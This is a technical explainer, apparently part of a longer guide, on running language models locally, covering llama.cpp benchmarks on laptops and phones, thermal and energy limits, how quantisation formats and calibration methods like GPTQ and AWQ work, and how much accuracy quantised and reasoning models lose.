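*Benchmarking llama.cpp on legacy hardware*, a privately run web page, lists llama-bench results for the same 7B model on computers released between 2011 and 2025. It presents them as order-of-magnitude estimates but documents the test conditions unusually well. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (Cai, Tian and colleagues, 2026) provides comparable figures for recent phones. The table includes only CPU results. The web page's figures are for processing a 512-token prompt (pp512) and generating 128 tokens (tg128), both without earlier text. Cai and colleagues used 256 tokens for each phase, with the phones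 cooled beforehand and their screens off.

| CPU and device | Year | RAM | Model and format | Threads | llama.cpp build | Prefill | Decode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Core i7-2640M, laptop | 2011 | 8 GB | Llama 2 7B, Q4_0 | 4 | 80f19b4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | *Benchmarking llama.cpp on legacy hardware* |
| Intel Core i5-3470T, mini PC | 2013 | 8 GB | Llama 2 7B, Q4_0 | 4 | 6878 | 2.3 | 2.5 | *Benchmarking llama.cpp on legacy hardware* |
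| Intel Core i7-8550U, laptop | 2018 | 16 GB | Llama 2 7B, Q4_0 | 8 | 6878 | 16.3 | 6.4 | *Benchmarking llama.cpp on legacy hardware* |
| AMD Ryzen AI 7 350, laptop | 2025 | 32 GB | Llama 2 7B, Q4_0 | 8 | 6878 | 35.8 | 10.3 | *Benchmarking llama.cpp on legacy hardware* |
| Exynos 2200, Galaxy S22 Ultra | 2022 | 8 GB | Llama 2 7B, Q3_K Small | 8 | 80f19b4 | 2.5 | 1.7 | *Benchmarking llama.cpp on legacy hardware* |
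| Snapdragon SM8650, Xiaomi 14 | 2023 | 16 GB | Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | 3 cores | eadc418 | 34.1 | 8.7 | Cai and colleagues |
| Snapdragon SM8850, OnePlus 15 | 2025 | 16 GB | Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | 3 cores | eadc418 | 58.6 | 14.3 | Cai and colleagues |
| Snapdragon SM8850, Xiaomi 17 | 2025 | 16 GB | Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | 3 cores | eadc418 | 85.4 | 12.6 | Cai and colleagues |

For comparison, the desktop PC in Son's tests, which had a Ryzen 9800X3D, decoded 14.6 tokens per second with a similar 7B file.

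Between the laptops of 2011 and 2025, prefill became 18 times as fast and decode about five times as fast. This fits the difference between the phases, since newer CPUs can process many more numbers with one instruction, while memory has improved more slowly. A laptop from 2018 already generates text slightly faster than people read.

Prefill is slow even on the 2025 laptop. At 36 tokens per second, the laptop would take nearly two minutes to process the 4,000-token document from the example before producing the first word. The integrated GPU on the same chip can shorten this wait. blog.majid.info's *Llama-bench on some consumer-grade AI hardware* lists another computer with a Ryzen AI 7 350, which ran Gemma 4 E4B on its integrated GPU. Prefill reached 291 tokens per second, which would cut the wait to 14 seconds, but decode reached only 6.7 tokens per second. The models differ, so the comparison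 is rough.

An integrated GPU does not always speed up inference. The 2018 laptop's built-in Intel graphics ran at 9.5 tokens per second in prefill and 4.0 in decode, slower than its CPU in both phases. The laptop's separate GeForce GTX 1050 graphics chip reached 207 in prefill and 16.6 in decode.

The three Snapdragon phones, which look surprisingly fast next to the laptops, are high-end models with 16 GB of memory. The older Galaxy S22 Ultra, with 8 GB, decoded more slowly than the laptop from 2011, even though its model file was smaller. Ehsani and colleagues also tried cheaper phones, but these had too little memory and overheated, so their models did not run reliably.

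### Phones and boards under sustained load

A llama-bench run may last only a few seconds, too short for a phone to heat up. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli and colleagues tested the effect of sustained queries by running a four-bit Qwen 2.5 1.5B on an iPhone 16 Pro, a Galaxy S24 Ultra, a laptop with an RTX 4050 graphics chip, and a Raspberry Pi 5 with a Hailo-10H add-on NPU.

Each device first rested for ten minutes at about 22°C. The researchers then loaded the model, discarded one warm-up answer, and sent the same 258-token request for a long essay on consciousness 20 times, pausing for one second between answers. The answers ranged from 564 tokens on the Raspberry Pi to 1,789 on the laptop, so the devices did not all work for the same length of time.

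| Device | Highest speed | Sustained speed | Battery used for 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4050 laptop, on battery | 138.9 | 131.7 | 12% |
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 | 23.7 | 5% |
| Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 | 10.4 | 7% |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with Hailo-10H | 6.9 | 6.9 | not applicable |

The iPhone slowed down from the third answer on, after less than a minute of generating text. It averaged 25 tokens per second for most of the test and settled at 23.7 (41.5 percent below its peak) when iOS reported its hottest thermal state. A benchmark of one or two answers would not have shown the slowdown. The phone still generated text well above reading speed, so someone chatting with it would hardly notice. An agent that generated text continuously would take about 1.7 times as long as the peak figure suggests.

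The S24 Ultra lost only 15 percent, but Tummalapalli and colleagues had chosen settings that kept it cool. The screen was off, and the phone processed the prompt in small portions. In earlier runs without these restrictions, Android had cut the graphics chip to its lowest frequency. The restrictions slowed prefill, which took 91 seconds for a prompt of fewer than 300 tokens.

Software also explains part of the low decode speed. The S24 Ultra has the same Snapdragon chip as the Xiaomi 14 tested by Cai and colleagues. They measured 16.8 tokens per second for the same model with MLC-LLM, the program used on the S24 Ultra, and 34.5 with llama.cpp on the CPU. Their phone was cool, so heat accounts for some of the gap between the two phones, but the chip can clearly run faster than 10 tokens per second.

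The Raspberry Pi was the slowest device and by far the steadiest. Its speed varied by 0.04 percent, and the NPU stayed at about 58°C. Tummalapalli and colleagues consider it suitable for background work but too slow for conversation, because a 500-token reply takes 72 seconds. However, a person would need longer than that to read the reply, and prefill took only 1.3 seconds, so the board could be fast enough for a patient user who reads the text as it appears.

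The reported average power for the board and NPU together is 1.87 watts, which is hard to reconcile with the idle power of about 3.5 watts listed for the same system. The NPU's own power supply had no sensor, so the measurement probably missed part of the consumption. The claim that the board runs on less than 2 watts needs checking with a meter at the power socket.

### NPUs read quickly but often write slowly

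Makers of phones and laptops advertise NPUs as the efficient way to run AI. Cai and colleagues compared them with CPUs and GPUs on four Android phones, using five programs and five models from 1B to 7B. They also read the power counters for each part of the chip. The following results are for the 1.5B Qwen 2.5 on a OnePlus 15, with llama.cpp on the CPU and GPU and GENIE, a program from the chip maker Qualcomm, on the NPU:

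| Part of the chip | Prefill (tokens per second) | Decode (tokens per second) | Energy per prompt token | Energy per answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | 300 | 55.7 | 15 mJ | 97 mJ |
| GPU | 755 | 50.3 | 11 mJ | 140 mJ |
| NPU | 1,464 | 23.0 | 5.6 mJ | 320 mJ |

In prefill, the NPU was almost five times as fast as the CPU and used about a third of the energy. In decode, it was less than half as fast and used more than three times the energy. Across their tests, Cai and colleagues found that decode used roughly two to four times as much energy on the NPU as on the CPU or GPU.

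In tests on a similar phone, the NPU could read about 40 GB per second directly from main memory, while the CPU and GPU managed 57 to 60. The NPU also has a much smaller cache. It works with calculations of a fixed size, so the program reserves space for a long text in advance and does unnecessary work while the text is still short.

By a rough calculation, the NPU would take 1.4 seconds to process a 2,000-token prompt (prefill) and 8.7 seconds to generate a 200-token answer (decode). The CPU would take 6.7 seconds for prefill and 3.6 for decode. Both total about 10 seconds, but the NPU would use 75 joules and the CPU 49. Running prefill on the NPU and decode on the CPU would take 5 seconds and 31 joules, if the phone could transfer the KV cache between them without using extra time or energy.

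An exception to this pattern occurs when GENIE stores intermediate results as 16-bit integers, which makes the NPU more than twice as fast in both phases. In this mode the NPU decoded the 7B Qwen model at 16.8 tokens per second on the OnePlus 15, compared with 14.3 on the CPU. But the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, was about 20 percent higher than in the best CPU version.

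An NPU also needs software that uses it well. llama.cpp processed the prompt on the OnePlus 15's NPU at 115 tokens per second, less than a tenth of GENIE's speed and slower than on the CPU. Its code used the NPU's vector unit but not the much more powerful matrix unit. Software also causes some of the high energy use, because the CPU keeps checking whether the NPU has finished, which can take up to 30 percent of the energy. Cai and colleagues estimate that better settings for the CPU's frequency, these checks and the NPU's sleep mode could save up to 53 percent of the energy.

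### Battery and heat

A single answer uses little energy. The iPhone in the sustained test could generate about 400 answers of 819 tokens on a full charge. The RTX 4050 laptop's graphics chip alone drew 34 watts, and the laptop's battery would last two to three hours under continuous use.

Larger models need more energy per token. *PolyQ* (2026), a paper on quantisation for CPUs, reports energy use for a 13B model at three bits per weight. With a standard quantisation method, a 16-core desktop processor used 6.0 joules per token, a laptop processor 2.8 and a small four-core chip 2.4. At 2.8 joules per token, a 300-token answer takes 0.23 watt-hours, so a 60 watt-hour laptop battery would last for about 260 answers if only the processor used power.

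Mixture-of-experts models can save energy. In phone tests by Ehsani and colleagues, one with 7 billion weights, about 1 billion of them active, used about as much energy as a dense model with 1 to 2 billion weights.

Running a model at full speed wastes energy when the user cannot read that fast. A chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher frequency, and its power rises with the square of the voltage. On one phone, Zou and colleagues found that a 20 percent lower decode speed gave 40 percent more tokens per joule. They count only the energy used by the NPU and memory, so the saving for the whole phone is smaller. Their control program picks the most energy-efficient frequencies that still meet a target speed. On phones, it raised the efficiency of the NPU and memory by up to 65 percent, but reduced the energy use of the whole device by at most 11 percent.

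Heat is often a more immediate problem than the battery. Zou and colleagues set 42°C as the limit for a comfortable phone case. At the highest frequencies, their phone passed this limit after 100 seconds and reached 45°C after 200. The eight-minute reasoning example would run for much longer than that. At lower frequencies the case takes longer to reach 42°C, but it may still get there under continuous use.

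Running a model locally does not necessarily save a phone's battery. When Zou and colleagues had a phone polish a text locally with its default settings, it drew more than 1.38 times as much power as when it sent the text to a server. This comparison excludes the server's power use.

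## How does quantisation shrink 32-bit weights to four bits?

Quantisation stores each weight as a small whole number, called a code, together with a scale that many weights share. Four bits allow 16 codes. To recover a weight, the program multiplies the weight's code by the scale. The result is close to the original weight but rarely equal to it. The method is the same for 32-bit and 16-bit weights.

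### The rounding formula

Kurt (2026), in *Which Quantization Should I Use*, a comparison of llama.cpp's formats, writes the two steps as

q = clip(round(w ÷ s) + z, q_min, q_max)

ŵ = s × (q − z)

where w is the original weight, q its code and ŵ the restored weight. The scale s is the distance between neighbouring restored values. The offset z is a whole number that shifts the range of codes when the weights are not centred on zero. "Clip" replaces a code outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one.

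The Q4_0 format has no offset. It uses the codes from −8 to 7 and sets the scale so that the weight furthest from zero gets the code −8. In the following block of eight invented weights, that weight is −0.40, so the scale is 0.40 ÷ 8 = 0.05.

| Weight | Weight ÷ 0.05 | Code | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| −0.40 | −8.0 | −8 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 0.07 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
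| 0.31 | 6.2 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| −0.22 | −4.4 | −4 | −0.20 | −0.02 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| −0.09 | −1.8 | −2 | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| 0.26 | 5.2 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

The average absolute error is about 0.014. Rounding alone causes an error of at most half a step, here 0.025, but clipping can cause a larger one. A weight of 0.39 would need the code 8, which does not exist, so it would get the code 7 and come back as 0.35, an error of 0.04.

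An offset helps when a block's weights lie mostly on one side of zero. The Q4_1 format stores the block's smallest weight, m, and restores each weight as ŵ = s × q + m, with codes from 0 to 15. If all the weights in a block lie between 0.10 and 0.40, Q4_0 has a step of 0.05 and wastes half its codes on negative numbers. Q4_1 spreads its 16 codes over just that range, so its step is 0.02.

### Outliers and block size

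Because the largest weight sets the scale, a single outlier makes the steps coarser for the whole block. If the second weight in the example were −2.40 instead of −0.40, the scale would be 0.30 and the codes would be 0, −8, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1. The outlier would decode to exactly −2.40, but four of the other seven weights would become zero. The average error of those seven would rise from 0.016 to 0.061.

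Small blocks limit the damage from an outlier weight. llama.cpp's older formats use blocks of 32 weights, so an outlier affects only 31 others. If a row of 4,096 weights shared one scale, an outlier would affect the other 4,095. But every block needs its own scale, and a 16-bit scale adds half a bit per weight in a block of 32 and two bits per weight in a block of eight.

The storage for a block of 32 weights is therefore:

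- Q4_0: 32 × 4 bits + one 16-bit scale = 144 bits, or 4.5 bits per weight
- Q4_1: 32 × 4 bits + a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit minimum = 160 bits, or 5 bits per weight
- Q8_0: 32 × 8 bits + one 16-bit scale = 272 bits, or 8.5 bits per weight

In FP32 the same block takes 1,024 bits, so Q4_0 makes it 7.1 times smaller. Compared with a 16-bit original, the factor is 3.6.

### The K formats and their mixtures

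The K formats save space by quantising the scales as well. Q4_K groups 256 weights into a superblock of eight blocks of 32. Each block stores a six-bit scale and a six-bit minimum, and the superblock stores two 16-bit multipliers, one for the scales and one for the minimums. If the multiplier for the scales is 0.001 and a block's stored scale is 50, the block's actual scale is 0.05.

A Q4_K superblock uses 256 × 4 = 1,024 bits for the weights, 8 × 12 = 96 bits for the blocks' scales and minimums, and 32 bits for the two shared numbers. That makes 1,152 bits, or 4.5 per weight. Q4_K therefore stores a minimum for every block, as Q4_1 does, but uses no more bits per weight than Q4_0.

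Q4_K is a format for storing a block of weights, while Q4_K_M specifies which formats to use across a whole file. According to datatab, who publishes quantised models on Hugging Face, Q4_K_M uses the six-bit Q6_K for half of the matrices that compute the values in the attention step and half of those that produce the output of the feed-forward step, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. It uses Q4_K for all the other matrices. The final S, M or L in a format's name stands for a small, medium or large mixture.

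Extra bits help more in some matrices than in others. *Quantization improvements for k_quants (#2707)*, a change to llama.cpp's code, raised two kinds of matrix to six bits in the first two layers of the Q4_K_S recipe. A Llama 2 file grew by less than one percent, from 3.563 to 3.592 GB, and the model's perplexity fell from 6.00 to 5.91. Using more bits for the attention value matrix also adds little to the file size in a model such as Llama 3.1 8B, where the matrix is small because several attention calculations share the same values.

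The recipes come from trial and error. EAddario (2025) calls presets like Q4_K_M heuristic and proposes an alternative for llama.cpp. The program would measure the error each format causes in each matrix, then distribute the bits to minimise the total error for a file size chosen by the user.

### How to find the true bits per weight

The number in a format's name is only a rough guide to the size of the file. The true figure follows from a short calculation:

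bits per weight = file size in bytes × 8 ÷ number of weights

Llama 3.1 8B has 8.03 billion weights, and its Q4_K_M file is 4.58 GiB. A GiB is about 1.074 billion bytes, so the file has 4.92 billion bytes, or 39.3 billion bits, which is 4.9 bits per weight. Mistaking GiB for GB would incorrectly give 4.56 bits per weight.

Published figures contain similar mistakes. Kurt puts Q4_K_M at about 4.5 bits per weight and Q3_K_L at about 3.6, but the file sizes in the same paper give 4.89 and 4.30. The table compares the bits per weight in each format's main block type with the average over a whole Llama 3.1 8B file. The averages come from *quantize*, the documentation for llama.cpp's conversion program, except the one for Q4_0, which is calculated from Kurt's file sizes.

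| Format | Bits per weight in the main block type | Bits per weight in the whole file | File size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 8.50 | 8.5 GB |
| Q6_K | 6.56 | 6.56 | 6.6 GB |
| Q5_K_M | 5.50 | 5.70 | 5.7 GB |
| Q4_K_M | 4.50 | 4.89 | 4.9 GB |
| Q4_0 | 4.50 | 4.64 | 4.7 GB |
| Q3_K_M | 3.44 | 4.00 | 4.0 GB |
| Q2_K | 2.63 | 3.16 | 3.2 GB |
| IQ1_S | 1.56 | 2.00 | 2.0 GB |

The gap between nominal and actual bits per weight is widest in the formats with the fewest bits, because the matrices that stay at higher precision take up a larger share of a small file. A "two-bit" Q2_K file, for example, averages more than three bits per weight.

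### What each lost bit costs in accuracy of the weights

If a weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between two neighbouring restored values, its error is spread evenly between −s/2 and s/2. The average squared error, or variance, is then s² ÷ 12. For the worked block, the formula gives 0.05² ÷ 12 = 0.00021, compared with an actual value of 0.00024.

With b bits and weights between −a and a, the step between adjacent quantised values is about 2a ÷ (2^b − 1). Removing one bit roughly doubles the step and so roughly quadruples the variance of the rounding error. The variance grows by a factor of 4.03 from eight bits to seven, 4.6 from four to three and 5.4 from three to two. Going from eight bits to four makes the step 17 times as large and the variance 289 times as large.

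This estimate assumes that no weights are clipped and that weights are spread evenly between the steps. Real weights cluster around zero and include some extreme values. In *Beyond 4 Bits*, Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) found that the kurtosis of the weights in three models was between 4.6 and 6.4. Kurtosis rises with the share of extreme values and is 3 for a bell curve. Multiplying the weights by a suitable rotation matrix, which blends each weight with many others, lowered the kurtosis to between 3.0 and 3.3.

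At two bits, the position of the four available values matters as much as their number. For the rotated weights, ordinary rounding in blocks of 128 gave a squared error equal to 25 percent of the weights' average square. Choosing the four values freely, with uneven spacing, reduced the error to about 12 percent. Using a codebook, a table from which the program picks eight weights at once, reduced it to 8 percent at the same size. The theoretical minimum for weights that follow a bell curve is 6.25 percent.

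GGUF also has four-bit formats with uneven spacing. One of them, MXFP4, places its values closer together near zero, where most weights lie. It uses 4.25 bits per weight because each block of 32 weights adds only an eight-bit scale.

Even an exact figure for the weight error would not show how much worse the model's answers become. Quantisation methods that caused almost no loss at four bits left the models tested by Sukthanker and colleagues close to random guessing at two bits.

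### Calibration: finding out which errors matter

A large error in a weight does little harm if the number it multiplies, called an activation, is always close to zero. Activations depend on the input text, so calibration runs sample text through the original model and records the activations in each layer. Most methods use 128 to 512 samples of general text.

**Importance matrices** are llama.cpp's version of this. A tool adds up the squared activations for each column of a weight matrix, and the total is the importance of the weights in that column. The conversion program multiplies each weight's squared error by its importance when searching for a block's best scale. Suppose the activation multiplied by the weight −0.22 in the worked block is ten times as large as the others, so the weight's importance is 100 instead of 1. With the scale 0.05, the block's weighted error is 0.0415. With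 0.055, the weight −0.22 is recovered exactly and the weighted error falls to 0.0020, although the unweighted squared error rises slightly. The model's file size and speed don't change.

Third-party builds often use an importance matrix. Atomic Chat's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, for example, contains files made from Meta's 16-bit weights with such a matrix and a mix of formats chosen by measurement. llama.cpp's smallest formats, whose names begin with IQ, rely on one.

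**GPTQ** rounds a layer's weights one column at a time, adjusting the columns not yet rounded to offset the error in the layer's output. The goal is to keep the average of ‖(W − Ŵ)x‖² small, where W is the original weights, Ŵ the rounded weights and x the recorded activations. If two weights in a row usually receive the same activation and rounding raises the first by 0.02, GPTQ lowers the second by 0.02 before rounding it, so their combined effect on the output hardly changes. The adjustments depend on the Hessian, a table of how strongly the activations vary together. Weights with large entries in this table matter most, and GPTQ rounds them more cautiously, according to *Resource-Efficient Language Models* (2025).

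The method is fast because all rows of the matrix share one Hessian and one column order. Frantar, Ashkboos and Hoefler (2022), in *GPTQ*, quantised models with 175 billion weights in about four hours of GPU time. The calculation assumes that, after training, small changes in the weights have no first-order effect on the model's error. *G$^2$PTQ* (2026) cites recent work in which dropping this assumption improves the result.

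**AWQ** protects the few weights that matter far more than the rest. *AWQ* (2023) reports that protecting one percent of the weights greatly reduces the error, and that activations are better than weight size for identifying which ones to protect. Storing these weights in more bits would slow the hardware down, so AWQ multiplies them by a factor before rounding and divides the matching activations by the same factor. With a factor of 2, the weight 0.12 in the worked block becomes 0.24, gets the code 5 and comes back as 0.25. Halving this gives 0.125, so the error drops from 0.02 to 0.005. A factor of 5 would turn the weight into 0.60, the largest in its block, and the coarser scale would make the other weights less accurate. AWQ uses activation statistics to find a factor that balances these two effects.

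Calibration after training recovers only part of the quality lost to rounding. vLLM's *iMatrix Importance-Weighted Quantization* compares the methods on Llama 3.1 8B at four bits with blocks of 128 weights. Perplexity is 6.24 for the 16-bit model and 6.96 after plain rounding. GPTQ lowers it to 6.92, AWQ to 6.89 and importance weighting to 6.85. Combining importance weighting with GPTQ gives 6.83, which reverses less than a fifth of the increase from rounding. These results cover one model and one test text, and the gains may be larger with fewer bits, where rounding causes larger errors.

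### Training a model to tolerate rounding

Quantisation-aware training lets the model adapt to rounding while it is still learning. The training program keeps a high-precision copy of every weight but computes the model's output with the rounded values. It then works out how each weight should change to reduce the error. A tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, so it seems to have no effect. The program therefore usually ignores the rounding in this step and applies the change to the high-precision copy. Many small changes add up until the weight moves to the next rounded value.

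Training can then produce weights quite different from the original ones, provided that they work well after rounding. GPTQ and similar methods are designed only to keep each layer close to the original. For Llama 3.1 8B, however, Sukthanker and colleagues estimate that full quantisation-aware training needs 112 GB of memory for the weights and training data structures, compared with 4 GB for four-bit quantisation after training. They favour a less demanding procedure that keeps the codes fixed and retrains only the scales or the codebook.

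Kimi K2.6, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained this way. Moonshot publishes it with four-bit weights, so users are not giving up a better 16-bit version. A third-party conversion, *Kimi K2.6 GGUF*, stores the experts in a modified Q4_0 and everything else in Q8_0. The file is 544 GiB (584 GB), which is still too large for a laptop. At 4.549 bits per weight, that size implies about a trillion weights, only around one percent of them in eight bits.

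The modification is meant to match Moonshot's own four-bit values. A converter that used different scales would round the weights a second time and lose some of the benefit of the training. According to a similar warning in llama.cpp, quantising an ordinary file that is already quantised can severely reduce its quality.

### Models with three-valued weights

Some models go further and allow each weight only the values −1, 0 and 1, multiplied by a shared scale. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so people also call these models 1.58-bit models. llama.cpp's TQ1_0 format packs most of the weights five to a byte, since five weights have 3⁵ = 243 possible combinations and a byte can hold 256 values. Including the scale, the format uses 1.69 bits per weight. Multiplying a number by one of these weights, before the scale is applied, requires only adding the number, subtracting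 it or skipping it.

Rounding an ordinary model's weights to three values is usually too crude. With a scale of 0.40, the weights in the worked block would become 0, −0.40, 0, 0.40, −0.40, 0, 0 and 0.40. Frantar and colleagues reported reasonable accuracy for GPTQ at two bits and even with three values, but the newer tests at two bits suggest that this does not hold for today's smaller models. A three-valued model therefore normally needs to be trained with its weights restricted to those values.

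By late 2026, some models of a useful size had three-valued weights. PrismML's Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B uses about 1.75 bits per weight, and its developers started from a capable model, Qwen 3.8 27B. Such models are still the exception, and users or other companies compress most of the open models discussed here only after release.

### What happens when the model runs

The weights stay packed in main memory while the model runs. For each Q4_0 block, a CPU core reads 18 bytes, splits each byte of codes into two four-bit numbers and calculates with them inside the processor. Qwen's *llama.cpp*, a guide for users of Alibaba's models, describes this as dequantising the weights during inference. The processor does not write a full-size copy back to main memory, because reading that copy would cancel the saving.

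llama.cpp often avoids restoring the weights one by one. It can round the activations to eight-bit codes for the duration of a calculation, also in blocks of 32, and use

Σ wᵢxᵢ ≈ s_w × s_x × Σ qᵢpᵢ

where q and p are the codes of the weights and the activations, and s_w and s_x are their scales. The core multiplies 32 pairs of small whole numbers, adds up the results, and applies the two scales once at the end.

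The core reads 18 bytes per block instead of the 64 that a 16-bit format would need, but it still performs 32 multiplications and must also unpack the weights. Quantisation therefore speeds up decode much more than prefill.

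## How much speed does quantisation gain and how much quality does it cost?

At about five bits per weight, a model typically generates text about twice as fast as its 16-bit original and scores almost the same on common benchmarks. Below four bits, errors grow quickly. Reasoning models are affected most, because they make more mistakes and generate more tokens per answer.

### One model in thirteen formats

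Kurt converted a single 16-bit file of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct into 13 GGUF formats with llama.cpp's own tool, which took 27 to 43 seconds per format. He then ran every version through the same five tests: GSM8K (school maths problems), HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a text), IFEval (following instructions exactly), MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions).

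Kurt also measured perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles. The model reads the text and gives a probability to each token that actually comes next. With N tokens and probabilities pᵢ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If a model gives three successive tokens the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

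The speed tests ran on a server with two Intel Xeon Platinum 8488C processors and 96 cores in total. The speeds are in tokens per second, for a 512-token prompt and a 128-token answer.

| Format | File size | Average score | Perplexity | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F16 | 16.1 GB | 69.5 | 7.32 | 79.6 | 2.8 |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 GB | 69.4 | 7.33 | 71.4 | 5.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 GB | 69.2 | 7.56 | 87.7 | 5.1 |
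| Q3_K_S | 3.7 GB | 65.5 | 8.96 | 57.4 | 9.9 |

### Which differences are noise

The standard errors of the scores range from about 0.4 points on MMLU to about 1.8 on IFEval. Combined, they give the five-test average a standard error of roughly 0.55 points, so a gap of less than about 1.5 points between two formats could be chance. The 1.5-point threshold is cautious because all versions answered the same questions.

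By that measure, Q8_0 and Q4_K_M are level with the original, but Q3_K_S is clearly worse. It lost 9.3 points on GSM8K, 5.0 on IFEval and 4.2 on MMLU, but only 0.6 on HellaSwag. The maths problems in GSM8K take several steps, and one wrong step can spoil the answer.

Four-bit quantisation may cause a small loss in quality that the average doesn't show. On MMLU, which has the most questions and the least noise, Q4_K_M scored 1.1 points below the original, and the slightly smaller Q4_K_S scored 1.4 points below.

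Quantisation also changed how the model wrote its answers. The GSM8K scores above include correct numbers written in any form, but a stricter score includes only those written in the form used in the prompt's examples. On the stricter score, the original model got 24.6 percent, Q4_K_M 14.5 percent and Q5_0 37.7 percent. These differences are far too large to be due to chance. A program that extracts answers automatically may therefore need retesting after a change of quantisation format, even if the model is just as accurate.

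Kurt recommends Q4_K_S as the general default, Q5_0 where quality matters more, and Q6_K or Q8_0 for staying closest to the original. Q5_0 is smaller than Q6_K and Q8_0 and had a higher average score, but its lead of 0.5 to 0.7 points is within the noise. These tests cannot be used to rank most of the formats between four and eight bits.

Perplexity is more sensitive. It rose by 0.1 percent for Q8_0, 3 percent for Q4_K_M and 22 percent for Q3_K_S. A large rise is a good warning of lost quality, but small differences do not predict performance on a particular task. Three five-bit formats had the same perplexity of 7.43, but their GSM8K scores ranged from 75.7 to 79.1.

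### Why the four-bit file was hardly faster

The Q4_K_M file is 42 percent smaller than the Q8_0 file, so if memory bandwidth alone set the speed, it should decode about 1.7 times as fast. It was only 2 percent faster. Multiplying file size by decode speed gives the approximate amount of data the server read per second:

| Format | File size | Decode (tokens per second) | Data read per second |
|---|---|---|---|
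| F16 | 16.1 GB | 2.83 | 45 GB |
| Q8_0 | 8.5 GB | 5.03 | 43 GB |
| Q6_K | 6.6 GB | 6.33 | 42 GB |
| Q5_K_M | 5.7 GB | 6.85 | 39 GB |
| Q4_K_M | 4.9 GB | 5.12 | 25 GB |
| Q4_0 | 4.7 GB | 4.36 | 20 GB |
| Q3_K_L | 4.3 GB | 7.93 | 34 GB |
| Q3_K_M | 4.0 GB | 6.52 | 26 GB |
| Q3_K_S | 3.7 GB | 9.91 | 36 GB |

All these figures are low. Kurt does not give the memory's rated speed, but each Xeon processor of this generation supports eight channels of DDR5-4800 memory, which can together deliver 307 GB per second. Even the F16 model used only about 7 percent of the combined memory bandwidth of two such processors. Son's eight-core desktop PC decoded a four-bit 7B model almost three times as fast as this server decoded Q4_K_M.

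One reason may be that each processor has its own memory and reads the other's more slowly. Too many threads could also have slowed the program. Kurt reports neither the number of threads nor where the program placed the data, so we cannot separate the two possible causes.

The four-bit formats, Q4_0, Q4_K_S and Q4_K_M, were the fastest in prefill but made the poorest use of bandwidth in decode. Q3_K_M, which stores some matrices in Q4_K, was slower than the larger Q3_K_L, which stores them in Q5_K. This suggests that the cause is llama.cpp's code for Q4_0 and Q4_K. The program can rearrange weights in these formats when it loads a model, which speeds up prefill but may have slowed decode on this server. Kurt did not test this explanation.

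Four-bit files are slow on some CPUs but not others. *Offline AI Modules* (Afariogun, Jenrola and Nezami, 2026) tested small models for offline voice assistants. On a Raspberry Pi 5, Qwen2.5 3B in Q4_K_M format decoded 6.1 tokens per second from a 1.9 GB file. Reading the whole file for each token uses nearly 12 GB per second of memory bandwidth, about 70 percent of the board's nominal 17 GB per second. The desktop PC in Son's tests used a similar share of its bandwidth. Kurt's speed column is therefore not a reliable guide for laptops, although the quality scores apply to the same files on any machine.

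### Four bits at three different speeds

A kernel is the routine that carries out one kind of calculation on a processor. Fewer bits save time only if the kernel reads the packed weights directly and unpacks them quickly. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* shows how much this matters for Qwen2.5 7B, run with 2,048 tokens of earlier text on an Nvidia L4, a data-centre GPU with fairly slow memory.

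| Version | Time per token | Speed compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 62.3 ms | 1.00 |
| Four bits, bitsandbytes | 59.4 ms | 1.05 |
| Four bits, AutoAWQ with Marlin kernels | 45.2 ms | 1.38 |
| 4.25 bits, ExLlamaV2 | 17.4 ms | 3.59 |

With a quarter of the weight data, the theoretical minimum is 13.1 ms. The bitsandbytes software unpacks the weights before multiplying them in BF16, which uses up most of the saving. The Marlin kernels were written for an older generation of GPUs, while ExLlamaV2 has kernels tuned for the L4's generation.

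The gain varies between models too. On a Jetson Orin NX, a small board with an Nvidia GPU, Afariogun and colleagues found that Q4_K_M models ran 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast as 16-bit ones, although the files were about a third of the size. Going from Q8_0 to Q4_K_M sped up Gemma 4 E2B by 55 percent and Qwen2.5 3B by only 10 percent. Running llama-bench on the user's own device with two or three candidate files takes a few minutes and is more reliable than estimating speed from file sizes.

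### What happens to reasoning models

Most of Kurt's tests need only a short answer. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, which leaves far more room for small errors to matter. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested five reasoning models from 1.5B to 32B. The smallest, a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gave these results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems:

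| Version | Correct answers | Average reasoning length |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 85.6% | 5,156 tokens |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 82.8% | 6,192 tokens |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 83.0% | 6,321 tokens |
| GPTQ, 3 bits | 71.6% | 6,813 tokens |
| AWQ, 3 bits | 47.0% | 23,444 tokens |

The three-bit AWQ version wrote 4.5 times as many tokens as the original and solved barely half as many problems. Larger models lost less accuracy. A 7B model quantised with the same three-bit method fell only from 93.2 to 91.2 percent. But even the 32B model fell from 76.7 to 60.0 percent on AIME, a much harder maths competition.

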